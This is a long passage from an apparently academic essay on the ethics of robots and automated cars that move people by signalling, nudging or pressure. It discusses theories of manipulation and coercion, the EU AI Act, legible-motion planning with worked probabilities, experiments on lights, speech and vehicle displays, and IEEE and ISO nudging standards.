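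Defining coercion in moral terms is open to a good objection. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, even if the officer is entirely in the right. Kiener notes that some philosophers therefore define coercion without moral terms, by the harm a person faces or by a difference in power. These definitions fit the police example better, but their supporters often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid or excuses a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mentions that Wertheimer allowed different baselines for different questions. The moral baseline is the relevant one when asking whether someone has been wronged.

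The choice of baseline matters for robots. Where people usually give way to delivery robots, as in Seoul, a pedestrian who has to step aside is no worse off than the statistical baseline, and the more often people give way, the weaker the grounds for complaint become. A planner's forecasts are statistical in the same sense, because they describe what people tend to do. Under the moral baseline, the complaint doesn't weaken as giving way becomes more common, but somebody has to decide who is entitled to the space. Traffic law settles that for many situations on the road but gives much less guidance in a two-metre passage.

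The baseline may also need to account for how the person got into difficulty. Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute islander work at very low pay, having prevented anyone on the island from building a boat. Zimmerman regards the offer as coercive because the islander's position should be compared with what it would have been without that interference. Similarly, if a car boxes a driver in but leaves one gap open, the gap should be compared with the options the driver would have had if the car had not boxed them in.

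A threat can be wrong even if the person making it would never carry it out. Suppose the porter would have stopped the trolley before it reached the man's foot. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a believable bluff of this kind is likely to be worse than a false warning about some other danger, such as a wet floor, and wrong in a different way. If so, the wrong in a threat cannot come only from the threatened act, and the fact that a machine would always have braked in time does not by itself make its threat acceptable.

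### When manipulation is wrong, and why

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If manipulation were always wrong, the interrogator would have to let the bomb go off.

A more moderate view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Another view is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which sometimes fails completely. Suppose the interrogator has an honest method that would work equally well. The interrogator ought to use it on the first view, but on the second has no moral reason to prefer it if the presumption has failed.

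Baron combines the two views, holding that misdirection in a sport is not wrong at all, because it is part of the game, but that manipulation elsewhere is wrong unless something more important justifies it. This seems the most plausible position for machines as well. The hider in Ghose and colleagues' game of hide-and-seek has no grounds for complaint when a robot steers them into revealing their strategy, because they agreed to play, but a pedestrian on the way to work has made no such agreement. Cohen goes further than Baron and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people constantly use it to put one another at ease. Their disagreement is partly about definitions, because Cohen counts as manipulation many kind influences that other philosophers would leave out.

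Harm is the simplest explanation for why manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Iago destroys Othello by manipulating him, and manipulative advertising costs people money. But people also often object to manipulation that was good for them.

Susser and colleagues think the deeper problem is the loss of autonomy, a person's ability to decide for their own reasons. People who do not know what influenced them cannot take it into account. This view has awkward cases too. Suppose Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend seems to have supported her autonomy, yet an honest way of helping would still have been better. Sarah Buss objects more generally that manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy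 and online manipulation* (2019), argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. They conclude that researchers have to test whether a technology reduces people's autonomy.

The remaining explanation is that manipulation disrespects people. Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The manipulator operates a person like a device. Renzo adds that manipulators use people's own ability to reason to serve the manipulator's ends, which would explain why manipulating someone can be wrong even when it is for their own good. Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct wrong, and holds that wrongful cases always violate some other right. That would be convenient for lawmakers, but it holds only if every wrongful case violates an independent right.

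These explanations lead to different judgments about small impositions. A pedestrian who takes one unnecessary step back has suffered almost no harm, so if only harm matters, a designer can nearly ignore that step until it happens thousands of times a day. If disrespect matters, causing even one such step may be a wrong, though hardly a serious one.

### Whether a machine can manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation refer to the manipulator's intentions. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to make someone fall short, and Susser and colleagues require intentional influence. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think coercion must come from a person or group, not from circumstances. If a planner has no human-like intentions, it cannot manipulate or coerce anyone under these definitions.

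This argument is weaker when the designers wanted the effect. Sadigh and colleagues, for example, intended their car to slow the driver down and rewarded it for doing so. The argument is stronger when the influence emerges from a general goal, as when a car merges ahead of people only because its score rewards arriving quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which software tries many versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets the most purchases. The software could settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

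People can apparently manipulate without meaning to. Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents serve to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Young children also manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans. If manipulation does not require conscious intention, a machine that lacks it might still manipulate.

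Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence seems to suit machines particularly well. The score that Sadigh and colleagues gave their car did not depend on whether the driver understood what was going on, so the car would have chosen the same manoeuvre even if it had given the driver no good reason to move. Klenk suggests that researchers could test for manipulation with causal models, which is much easier with a planner than with a person because an engineer can change the score and run the planner again. A sceptic can reply that a planner cannot be careless, because carelessness is a failure to care and only something capable of caring can fail to do so.

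Some philosophers compromise by saying that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". It may be more useful to ask about the designers, who could have checked how their machine gets people to move and are responsible if they didn't take enough care. This is true whether or not the machine itself can manipulate, and it avoids the mistake of blaming the software for something its makers could have foreseen.

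### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act similarly regulates the people who supply and use AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) forbids them to market or use a system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where this distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists both among the practices that the European Commission considers contrary to fundamental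 rights.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, because a technique's effect is enough. The word "purposefully" in the ban still leaves room for legal dispute about intent.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission published draft guidelines on them that month, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) described as neither binding nor yet formally adopted. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated 29 July. The EU amended the Act in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.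 The amendments delay some compliance duties and add restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the law's main provisions as unchanged.

Article 5 can cover robots as well as screens and chatbots, because the Act defines an AI system partly by outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which includes the decisions that move a robot. The other conditions are harder to satisfy. A robot that drives openly at a pedestrian pressures them, but it is not obviously using a manipulative technique in the Act's sense. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the provision as aimed at subtle manipulation that people do not notice. A lurch designed to look falsely like the start of a collision is a better candidate, since it is deceptive. Even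 so, a pedestrian who takes one step back has not suffered significant harm, though the case would be different if the step was likely to take them off the kerb and into traffic.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies even without secrecy or deception. It might cover a robot that had learned to crowd people with walking sticks more closely because they give way sooner, if this was likely to make someone fall.

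Article 2 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, applies only a handful of provisions to high-risk AI in products such as motor vehicles, and Article 5 is not among them. On a literal reading, Article 5's bans may therefore not apply to the software that drives automated cars, and protection would have to come from vehicle safety law. For pavement robots, Article 5 probably covers a few dangerous cases but not most everyday ones, where each person loses only a little.

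### Tests that the accounts supply

No single definition covers every example, but Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often do without one. It is enough to identify the feature that makes an influence look suspicious and ask whether that feature is a problem. The accounts of manipulation and coercion supply these questions:

- Could the person easily find out what is influencing them, and how?
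- Does the influence depend on a false belief, on fear out of proportion to the danger, or on distraction from something important?
- What does it cost the person to refuse, and did the machine or its designers add that cost to make them comply?
- Would the machine have acted in the same way if its action had given the person no good reason to move?
- If the person refuses, will they be worse off than they are entitled to be, and do they have a reasonable alternative to giving in?
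- Did the designers take enough care to find out how their machine gets people to move?

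## Signaling: showing what the machine will do

Signaling does well on most of these questions. A pedestrian who sees an arrow on the floor knows what is influencing them, the arrow gives them a true belief, and they can ignore it without penalty. The machine benefits too, because people who know where it is going can keep out of its way without being pressured. But a signal works only if people notice it, understand it and act on it, and experiments show that they often don't.

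### Predictable and legible motion

Every moving machine signals through its movement, whether or not its designers intend it to. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties of movement that engineers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement so far. The word "legible" comes from handwriting, which people scrawl out of habit in a diary but write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

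Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, which means keeping some cost low. If the cost is the length of the path in metres, the probability that the observer gives to a goal G is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

C is the distance the robot has already covered. V_G(Q) is the shortest distance from its current position Q to the goal G, and V_G(S) is the shortest distance from its starting point S to G. P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to the goal before the robot moved. A goal becomes less probable if the robot's route would be a roundabout way of reaching it.

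Suppose a robot crosses a lobby towards one of two doors. Each door is 10 metres away, they are 20° apart as seen from the robot, and a pedestrian at first thinks them equally likely. The robot is going to the right-hand door and drives 4 metres straight towards it. It is now 6 metres from that door and about 6.39 metres from the other. The distance covered and the starting distances are the same for both doors, so they cancel, and the probability of the right-hand door is:

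exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−6.39)) ≈ 0.60

The robot has covered 40 per cent of the distance by the most efficient route, and the pedestrian can do little better than guess. Now suppose that it sets off at 20° to the right of the direct line, away from the left-hand door. After 4 metres it is 6.39 metres from the right-hand door and about 7.40 metres from the left-hand one:

exp(−6.39) / (exp(−6.39) + exp(−7.40)) ≈ 0.73

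Compared with driving straight, the robot has made less progress towards its own door, but much less towards the wrong one. If it then heads directly for its door, the trip is about 39 centimetres longer. The detour also makes the motion less predictable. Under the same assumptions, a pedestrian who knew the robot's goal would consider this route about a third less probable than the straight one.

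These figures depend on how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If each extra metre counted twice as much against a route, the probabilities would be 0.69 and 0.88. Dragan and Srinivasa's examples penalize squared speed instead of length, which also makes the straight path the most predictable but gives different probabilities.

To compare whole paths, they average the probability of the true goal G* over the trip:

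legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ is the path and f(t) is a weight that favours early moments, such as T − t for a trip lasting T seconds. With that weight, the observer's belief one second into a ten-second trip counts nine times as much as the belief after nine seconds. Early beliefs matter more because a pedestrian who works out the goal at the last moment has no time to use the information.

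The planner starts with the most predictable path and changes it in small steps that raise the score. The resulting path swings away from the wrong goal, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate its movement. Animators have long exaggerated movement in this way to make a character's intentions clear.

In the simplest case with two goals, the score keeps rising the further the path bends, so a planner that only optimised the score would send the robot on a very long detour. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost at a limit, β. If there is an obstacle on the outer side of the bend, the legible path also passes closer to it than an observer would expect. In a lobby, that obstacle could be a second pedestrian, and the robot would move closer to them to make its goal clear to the first.

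### How well people read legible motion

The 2013 experiment tested whether the two properties conflict. In it, 432 people watched online videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants rated how well the movement matched their expectations. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher.

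The legible movements scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The predictable movements matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

HERB did not fit the theory, since people found its legible reach at least as predictable as its direct one. The team asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to pass the other object without knocking it over, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a serious problem for the observer model, which needs a single cost function, because these observers did not share one.

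A second experiment, with 297 people, varied the limit β for the moving dot. Moderate exaggeration helped a good deal, but going further brought no more benefit. Another 90 people then watched the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

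### Motion, lights or words

Machines can also signal with lights, displays and speech. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared these channels on one robot, the four-legged Spot. They showed 210 people ten short videos each, in which the robot met a pedestrian at a crossing, turned, passed someone or started to move. Participants then chose what it would do next from six options. The share of correct answers was about:

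- 14 per cent with no signal
- 44 per cent with body movements, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way
- 58 per cent with lights
- 82 per cent with speech
- 88 per cent with text.

With no signal, people did no better than chance. Text had an advantage in this test because the robot displayed "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answer options was "Turn Left". The result shows that text is clear to people who can read it and have time to do so. The body movements were at a disadvantage because the team had not optimised them for legibility. They raised accuracy, but people who saw them were slightly less confident than people who saw no signal.

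Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may make lights, text and speech seem more effective than they are. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* by running nearly the same study twice, with 97 people online and 139 in a Munich science museum. Their robot was a wheeled base with a strip of lights. In half of the trials, it used only the lights. In the other half, a small humanoid robot mounted on top turned its head, gestured and spoke. To announce a left turn, for example, the base ran a yellow light along the strip, or the humanoid looked left, pointed and said "Turning left."

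The share of people who understood each message, across both settings, was:

| Message | Lights | Gestures and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

Across all the messages tested, people interpreted 65 per cent correctly online but only 35 per cent in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. Different people took part in each setting, and museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from seeing a real robot. Schreiter and colleagues suggest noise, distraction and viewing angle as likely causes. Whatever the cause, the 88 per cent from an online survey is probably too high for a busy pavement.

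The lights did best where they relied on a familiar convention. When something blocked the robot's way, 77 per cent of people understood from pulsing red lights that something was wrong, compared with 54 per cent when the humanoid pointed at the obstacle and spoke, and 28 per cent when it pointed without speaking. The yellow light copied a car's indicator, but most people did not recognise it as one on a robot indoors. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for simple states such as errors, and a combination of channels to show where the robot is about to go.

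*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots should communicate mainly through motion. Lights and speech should supplement motion that people can already understand, rather than make up for unclear motion. If people still cannot tell what the robot is about to do, it should give way or ask. This is a position paper, and the survey results seem to count against it, since people understood words far better than body movements. But a display is separate from the wheels, so it can announce one thing while the machine does another. Cohen and colleagues tested such conflicts, including text announcing a right turn while the robot leaned left. People were no less confident than when they had no signal, which suggests that they do not always treat a contradiction as a warning.

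People may also understand a signal without acting on it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in holes. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was making a mistake. The arm was programmed to succeed in 75 per cent of trials for some participants and 25 per cent for others. People tended to withhold corrections that the worse robot needed and to make corrections that the better robot did not need. When the arm's motion was legible, they reacted more readily to the better robot's errors than to the worse one's. A planner that models everyone as responding to a clear signal in the same way will therefore sometimes be wrong.

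### Scenes with many possible goals

Most tests of legible motion have used two or three well-separated objects. A real table or pavement has many more possible goals, and judging by the observer model, this will make the robot's goal harder to signal. If there are three goals in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, swinging away from the left-hand goal takes it towards the right-hand one. The most legible path is then the straight one, so exaggeration cannot help.

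In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested this in person with 40 people and two robots. One robot reached for one of five evenly spaced objects, and the other for one of 20 objects bunched together. The arm paused along the way while participants ranked their guesses about its target. The guesses were significantly worse in the cluttered scene (p < 0.0001), both for an established legible planner and for the team's own new one. Some of the decline was inevitable, because a random guess is right one time in five with five objects but only one time in 20 with 20 objects. The study also changed the number of objects and their spacing at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects.

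The new planner treats every object except the target as something that pushes the arm away. It performed about as well as the older planner with five objects and significantly better with 20. After the first part of the movement, however, people were still unsure which of the 20 objects the arm was reaching for. Many asked for smoother, straighter movements, and some disliked how the older planner made the arm hover above the objects before dropping onto one. These requests are for predictable motion, which a planner should depart from according to the theory of legibility.

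*A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten ways of scoring legibility and found that the viewing angle affected how well people could read a movement. A swing to the right is obvious from behind the robot but much less obvious from the side. In a crowd, a path that is legible to one pedestrian may therefore be ambiguous to another.

### Displays on automated vehicles

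Pedestrians often rely on a driver's eye contact or wave as well as the car's speed. An automated car may have no driver to give these signs, so manufacturers and researchers have designed lights, symbols and projections for the outside of the vehicle. These are usually called external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs. One Mercedes concept car projects a zebra crossing onto the road in front of it.

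Displays on automated cars can help pedestrians understand what the cars will do. In a road-crossing experiment, *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that participants hesitated more and understood the situation less well with an automated car than with a human-driven one. A display on the automated car reduced their hesitation and improved their understanding. Participants found it even easier to understand what the car would do after someone had explained the display to them, but pedestrians on a street may not get that explanation.

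A larger worry is that people will believe the display and stop watching the car. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 60 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, a nine-metre room with a street projected around the participant. In each of 50 trials, a car came round a corner at 48 kilometres per hour and the participant decided whether to walk across. Some cars gave way, and on three-quarters of those a band of white light pulsed around the body. Participants trusted these cars more and stepped out earlier in front of them.

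In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, or a little under three seconds, but the car did not slow down. Thirty-five per cent of participants walked onto the road. The team had expected more mistakes from people used to the light coming on a second before the car braked than from people used to it coming on a second after. They found no significant difference, so delaying the signal until the car is visibly slowing may not be enough to prevent this error.

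People may take more care on a real road, where a car can hurt them, than in a simulation. But the participants had met only 36 cars before the failure, and every light they had seen had been accurate. A pedestrian in a city with automated taxis could see thousands of accurate displays before the first false one.

People may quickly regain trust in a signal that has failed once. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people cross a virtual street 12 times. The car showed a green figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not. For half of the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial. Their trust and sense of safety fell sharply, then recovered quickly over the three remaining crossings. The sample is very small, and some of the nine affected people saw a harmless error, in which the car showed the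 hand but stopped. Even so, people were soon willing to rely again on a display whose error rate, one in 12 crossings, would be lethal on a real street.

A display can also mislead when it is working correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car may be stopping for a different pedestrian or for something further down the road. The light is then accurate, but anyone who takes it as an invitation to cross is mistaken. Similarly, on multi-lane roads, a crossing projected by one car doesn't show whether a car in the next lane will stop. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests that nearby cars could coordinate their signals, and that a projection could cover both lanes to show how far the safe area extends. It also recommends that displays add to the cues people already take from a car's movement.

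### Whether a true signal is always permissible

Signaling can seem acceptable as long as the signal is true. If manipulation works by trickery or pressure, a machine that only tells people the truth seems to avoid both. Legible motion also rewards the planner when the observer forms a true belief, whether or not the observer then moves. By Klenk's test, this puts it closer to persuasion than the car that Sadigh and colleagues rewarded for slowing drivers down.

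This advantage comes from the designers' choice of score, not from the observer model, which can just as easily be used to hide a goal. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a planner with a setting that runs from highly legible to deliberately ambiguous, though they tested it only in simulation. A designer could also have a robot signal only the truths that make people move. For instance, it might announce a turn when this clears the path, but stay silent when uncertainty would make people give it more room. Every announcement would be true, but the robot would be using true statements to steer people, as the doctor in Susser and colleagues' example did with the 10 per cent death rate.

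True signals also take up attention. One robot saying "Turning left" is helpful, but 20 of them on the same street would be a nuisance and could make people miss an important warning. Combining channels does not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues found that people were no more accurate with two matching signals than with a single clear one, perhaps because they had more to process. The white light in the museum study also wasted attention. Schreiter and colleagues chose a pulse rate that catches people's eye, but only 39 per cent of people understood that the robot was signaling for their attention, while the others had to interpret a flashing light and learned little from it.

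Not everyone can perceive or understand a given signal. A blind pedestrian cannot see arrows or coloured lights, a deaf one cannot hear speech, and a small child or a visitor who does not know the language cannot read text. People with good eyesight can also miss visual signals. In pilot tests by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, some participants did not notice the original light band, so the team made it brighter.

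Missing a signal can be more dangerous than if the machine had given none, because the machine may behave differently after signaling. Suppose a car slows for a bend while displaying a hand that means "wait". A sighted pedestrian stays on the kerb. A blind pedestrian hears the car slow down, concludes that it is giving way and steps out. The display was accurate, but the sound of the car slowing was misleading without it. If the car's planning also relies on the assumption that everyone will obey the hand, the car may be slower to brake.

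Average accuracy therefore understates the value of repeating a message in several channels. A spoken message may add nothing for a survey participant who has already read the text, but it may be the only version that a blind pedestrian receives. Too much repetition can overload people, so designers have to decide which messages are important enough to repeat. A message that someone needs in order to avoid being hit is a much better candidate than an announcement that the robot is making a delivery.

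### Information and threats

The yellow hand in Holländer and colleagues' study meant that the car would not stop. It warns a pedestrian on the kerb of a danger in time to avoid it. It also gets them to stay back the same way a threat would, by showing that they may be hit if they step out. The display and the danger can be identical in a warning and a threat, so the difference must lie elsewhere. The previous section's account of coercion suggests looking at why the danger exists and what the pedestrian is entitled to.

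Sometimes a car cannot stop in time, whatever its software does. The simulated cars in Leeds needed 30 metres to stop when they braked at their firmer rate, and even an emergency stop from the same speed takes roughly 11 metres. If a pedestrian is about to step out five metres ahead, a horn or a flashing hand truthfully warns them that the car cannot stop in time, and it would be wrong not to give the signal.

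If the car is 40 metres away, it can stop, so "I will not stop" describes a decision. Whether this is a threat depends on the moral baseline, meaning what the pedestrian is entitled to. Where the car has right of way, a pedestrian who has to wait is no worse off than that baseline, and the hand signals a plan the car may legitimately follow. At a crossing where the pedestrian has priority, the same hand signals that they must give up their turn or risk injury. An accurate signal is still a threat here, and is more frightening because the danger is real.

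To check whether a car's display only reports a danger or uses that danger to make a pedestrian wait, engineers can rerun the planner on the assumption that the pedestrian cannot see the display. If the car still keeps its speed for an independent reason, such as a green light, the display only reports the danger. If the car slows down, the original plan relied on the display to make the pedestrian wait, and the danger was part of how it did so. Engineers also need to ask who was entitled to go first, because a reckless car would keep its speed whether or not the pedestrian could see the display. The same questions apply to a robot that edges forward, although its movement is both the signal and the danger.

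Nearly every automated car would brake if someone stepped out and there was room to stop, so a display that reads "I will not stop" is a bluff. An honest message would be closer to "I plan to keep going, but I will brake if you step out". It gives pedestrians the information they need without threatening them, but they also learn from it that they can make the car stop whenever they like, which is the problem Soni and Fox raised.

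A completely honest machine may therefore make less progress, but the loss is probably smaller than in the game of chicken, because people also give way for reasons other than fear. If pedestrians make way as readily as those Pelikan and colleagues filmed, a robot that clearly shows where it is going may not need to show what will happen if they stay put.

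## Nudging: arranging the situation so that people choose to move

A robot can also get people to move by standing in the right place. If the delivery robot is half a metre wide and waits against the left-hand wall, it leaves a gap of 1.5 metres in the two-metre passage. A pedestrian about half a metre wide who keeps to the right-hand wall then passes the robot at the required distance of one metre.

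The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" for this kind of influence in 2008. One of their examples is the cash machine that returns the card before it dispenses the money, so that people don't leave the card behind. They considered the approach mild because "choices are not blocked, fenced off, or significantly burdened" (quoted in Borenstein and Arkin, 2015, *Robotic Nudges*). They also wanted nudges to help people make better decisions, but a robot's nudge can leave every option open and still mainly help the robot.

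Engineers also call edging "nudging". *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), for example, describes a human driver "trying to nudge in front" of an automated car. Edging does not fit the description above, because anyone who refuses to give way risks a collision.

The choice has to be easy in practice as well as in theory. If the same robot parks in the middle of the passage, it leaves 75 centimetres on each side. Most people can still squeeze past, but a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide has only five centimetres to spare. For some people, moving the robot less than a metre has turned the nudge into an obstruction.

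A robot cannot rely on a nudge alone to satisfy a strict constraint, because people are free not to follow it. If a pedestrian walks down the middle of the 1.5-metre gap, even the robot by the wall must back out in time to avoid breaking its rule, because the pedestrian would pass only half a metre away.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. The suspicious ones mostly exploit a bias, as when a doctor chooses whether to quote a death rate or a survival rate. Leaving people a wide gap to pass through is less suspicious. They may take it without thinking, but it is the easier way through, so they would have the same reason to take it if they did think. This is less true of a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level, since fruit is no healthier there than on the bottom shelf.

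In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin count a speed bump as a nudge because it makes drivers slow down. It is a borderline case. Slowing down delays drivers by only a few seconds, but the bump works by jolting those who drive fast, and a high enough bump would damage their cars.

### Who knows, who benefits and who decides

Borenstein and Arkin focus mainly on companion robots, which live with people and might encourage them to behave better. In one of their examples, a robot taps a parent who is working, to draw attention to a child who has been alone in front of the television for a long time. They ask whether the person should be aware of such a nudge, who benefits from it, and how much control the person should have.

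A robot can nudge openly, by saying "please stop doing that", or subtly, by crossing its arms and tilting its head. Arkin was investigating whether subtle cues influence people more than a lecture does. If they do, designers who measure only compliance will tend to favour the nudges that people are least likely to notice.

A reminder to take medicine is for the person's own good, and Borenstein and Arkin assume for the sake of argument that such nudges are sometimes acceptable. The tap on the parent is harder to defend because it is for the child's benefit and the parent may take it as an accusation. A delivery robot's nudge is even harder to defend on these grounds because it usually benefits mainly the company that runs the robot. The pedestrian gets a clear way past, but only needs one because the robot is there.

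On control, Borenstein and Arkin compare three designs:

- **Opt in.** The robot nudges only in ways that its owner has deliberately selected.
- **Opt out.** The robot nudges by default until its owner changes the setting. This affects more people, because most leave defaults alone, but owners may come to feel that the technology controls them.
- **No way out.** The robot has no off switch for nudging, much as some cars have speed limiters, and the only escape is not to buy or use it. The justification is that the good of society outweighs the owner's freedom.

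Pedestrians have none of these controls, because they did not buy the robot and cannot change its settings. They can avoid it only by avoiding the street. Since they control only how they respond on the spot, it matters more for them than for an owner that each nudge is easy to decline. Borenstein and Arkin also think that whether a robot may nudge someone depends partly on how familiar the two are, and a pavement robot is unfamiliar to nearly everyone it meets. For comparison, a parent may offer a child a reward for behaving well, but a stranger usually may not.

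### A standard still in draft

Borenstein and Arkin noted in 2015 that engineers' codes of ethics gave no specific guidance on whether designers may manipulate a user's behaviour, except perhaps for safety. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, later began project P7008 to write a standard on nudging. The document that authorised the project, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), gave the working group until the end of 2021.

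P7008 has reached the draft stage, but IEEE has not approved it as a standard. IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA (2025), reports that the standards board extended the project's authorisation in December 2025 to 31 December 2026. The *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (IEEE SA, 2026) lists dozens of requests to extend other projects, but none for P7008. The board's last meetings of the year run from 7 to 9 December, according to the *IEEE Standards Association Governance Meetings Schedule*, so it has little time left to approve the standard or extend the project again.

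IEEE has also changed its description of the project. As late as June 2026, it defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's idea, because it includes hidden manipulation and does not require the person's options to stay open. By August, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* instead described processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating systems that influence behaviour "by subtle means". It would also require organisations to produce evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm.

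Such evidence would be useful for pavement robots, since an outsider can rarely tell why a robot stopped where it did. The word "subtle" could be a problem, because a robot driving straight at someone is not subtle. *Wanted*, a call for contributors from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, describes a planned framework based on "informed, non-coerced choice", which would count against that robot if the final text applies to it.

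An international standard on nudging by AI, ISO/IEC 25029, is also in draft. The British version, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 25029. Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging* (2026), dates from June. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia describes the standard's subject as a type of digital nudge, so it may not cover a robot's choice of where to stand.

### Cars that sort drivers into lanes

Automated cars can follow one another closely, in a platoon, because they can coordinate their driving. They have to leave a longer gap behind a human driver. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes that automated cars rearrange the traffic so that as many of them as possible are directly behind one another.

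Let L be the length of a car, h the normal gap, h̄ the short gap between two automated cars, and α the share of cars that are automated. If the cars are in random order, the chance that a car and the one in front are both automated is α². The average length of road that each car takes up is then:

L + α²h̄ + (1 − α²)h

If all the automated cars in the lane form one long platoon, it is:

L + αh̄ + (1 − α)h

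In the team's realistic example, L is 4 metres, h is 30 and h̄ is 11. If 60 per cent of the cars are automated, each car takes up 27.2 metres in random order and 22.6 metres with a platoon, so platooning raises the number of cars per kilometre of lane from about 37 to 44. This 20 per cent gain is the most the method can achieve with these distances. In a standard traffic model, it would cut congestion delay by about half, and human drivers would benefit too.

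The automated cars rearrange the traffic in three steps. They first move into their assigned lanes, sometimes by merging into small gaps and relying on the drivers behind to brake. Then, in any lane meant only for automated cars, each automated car checks for a human driver behind it and, if there is one, slows down to get the driver to move one lane to the right. Finally, the automated cars in the remaining mixed lane form a group. The cars choose their movements using the planner that Sadigh and colleagues developed in 2016.

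Lazar and colleagues simulated 20 cars on a two-lane road, using software in place of human drivers. Capacity was generally between that of randomly ordered cars and that of perfect platoons, and came closest to that of perfect platoons when few cars were automated. They warn that differences between real people could have a large effect. By their formula, grouping the cars in the mixed lane of a two-lane road with these distances adds at most 9 per cent to the capacity achieved by the best assignment of cars to lanes, so some of the pressure on drivers would achieve fairly little.

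A driver behind one of these cars can stay there, but the car has slowed down to make staying worse. This fits what Sunstein calls "sludge", deliberate efforts to make an action harder than necessary so that people won't choose it. A sign reserving the lane would also keep human drivers out, but they would know about the rule and could complain to the road authority that made it.

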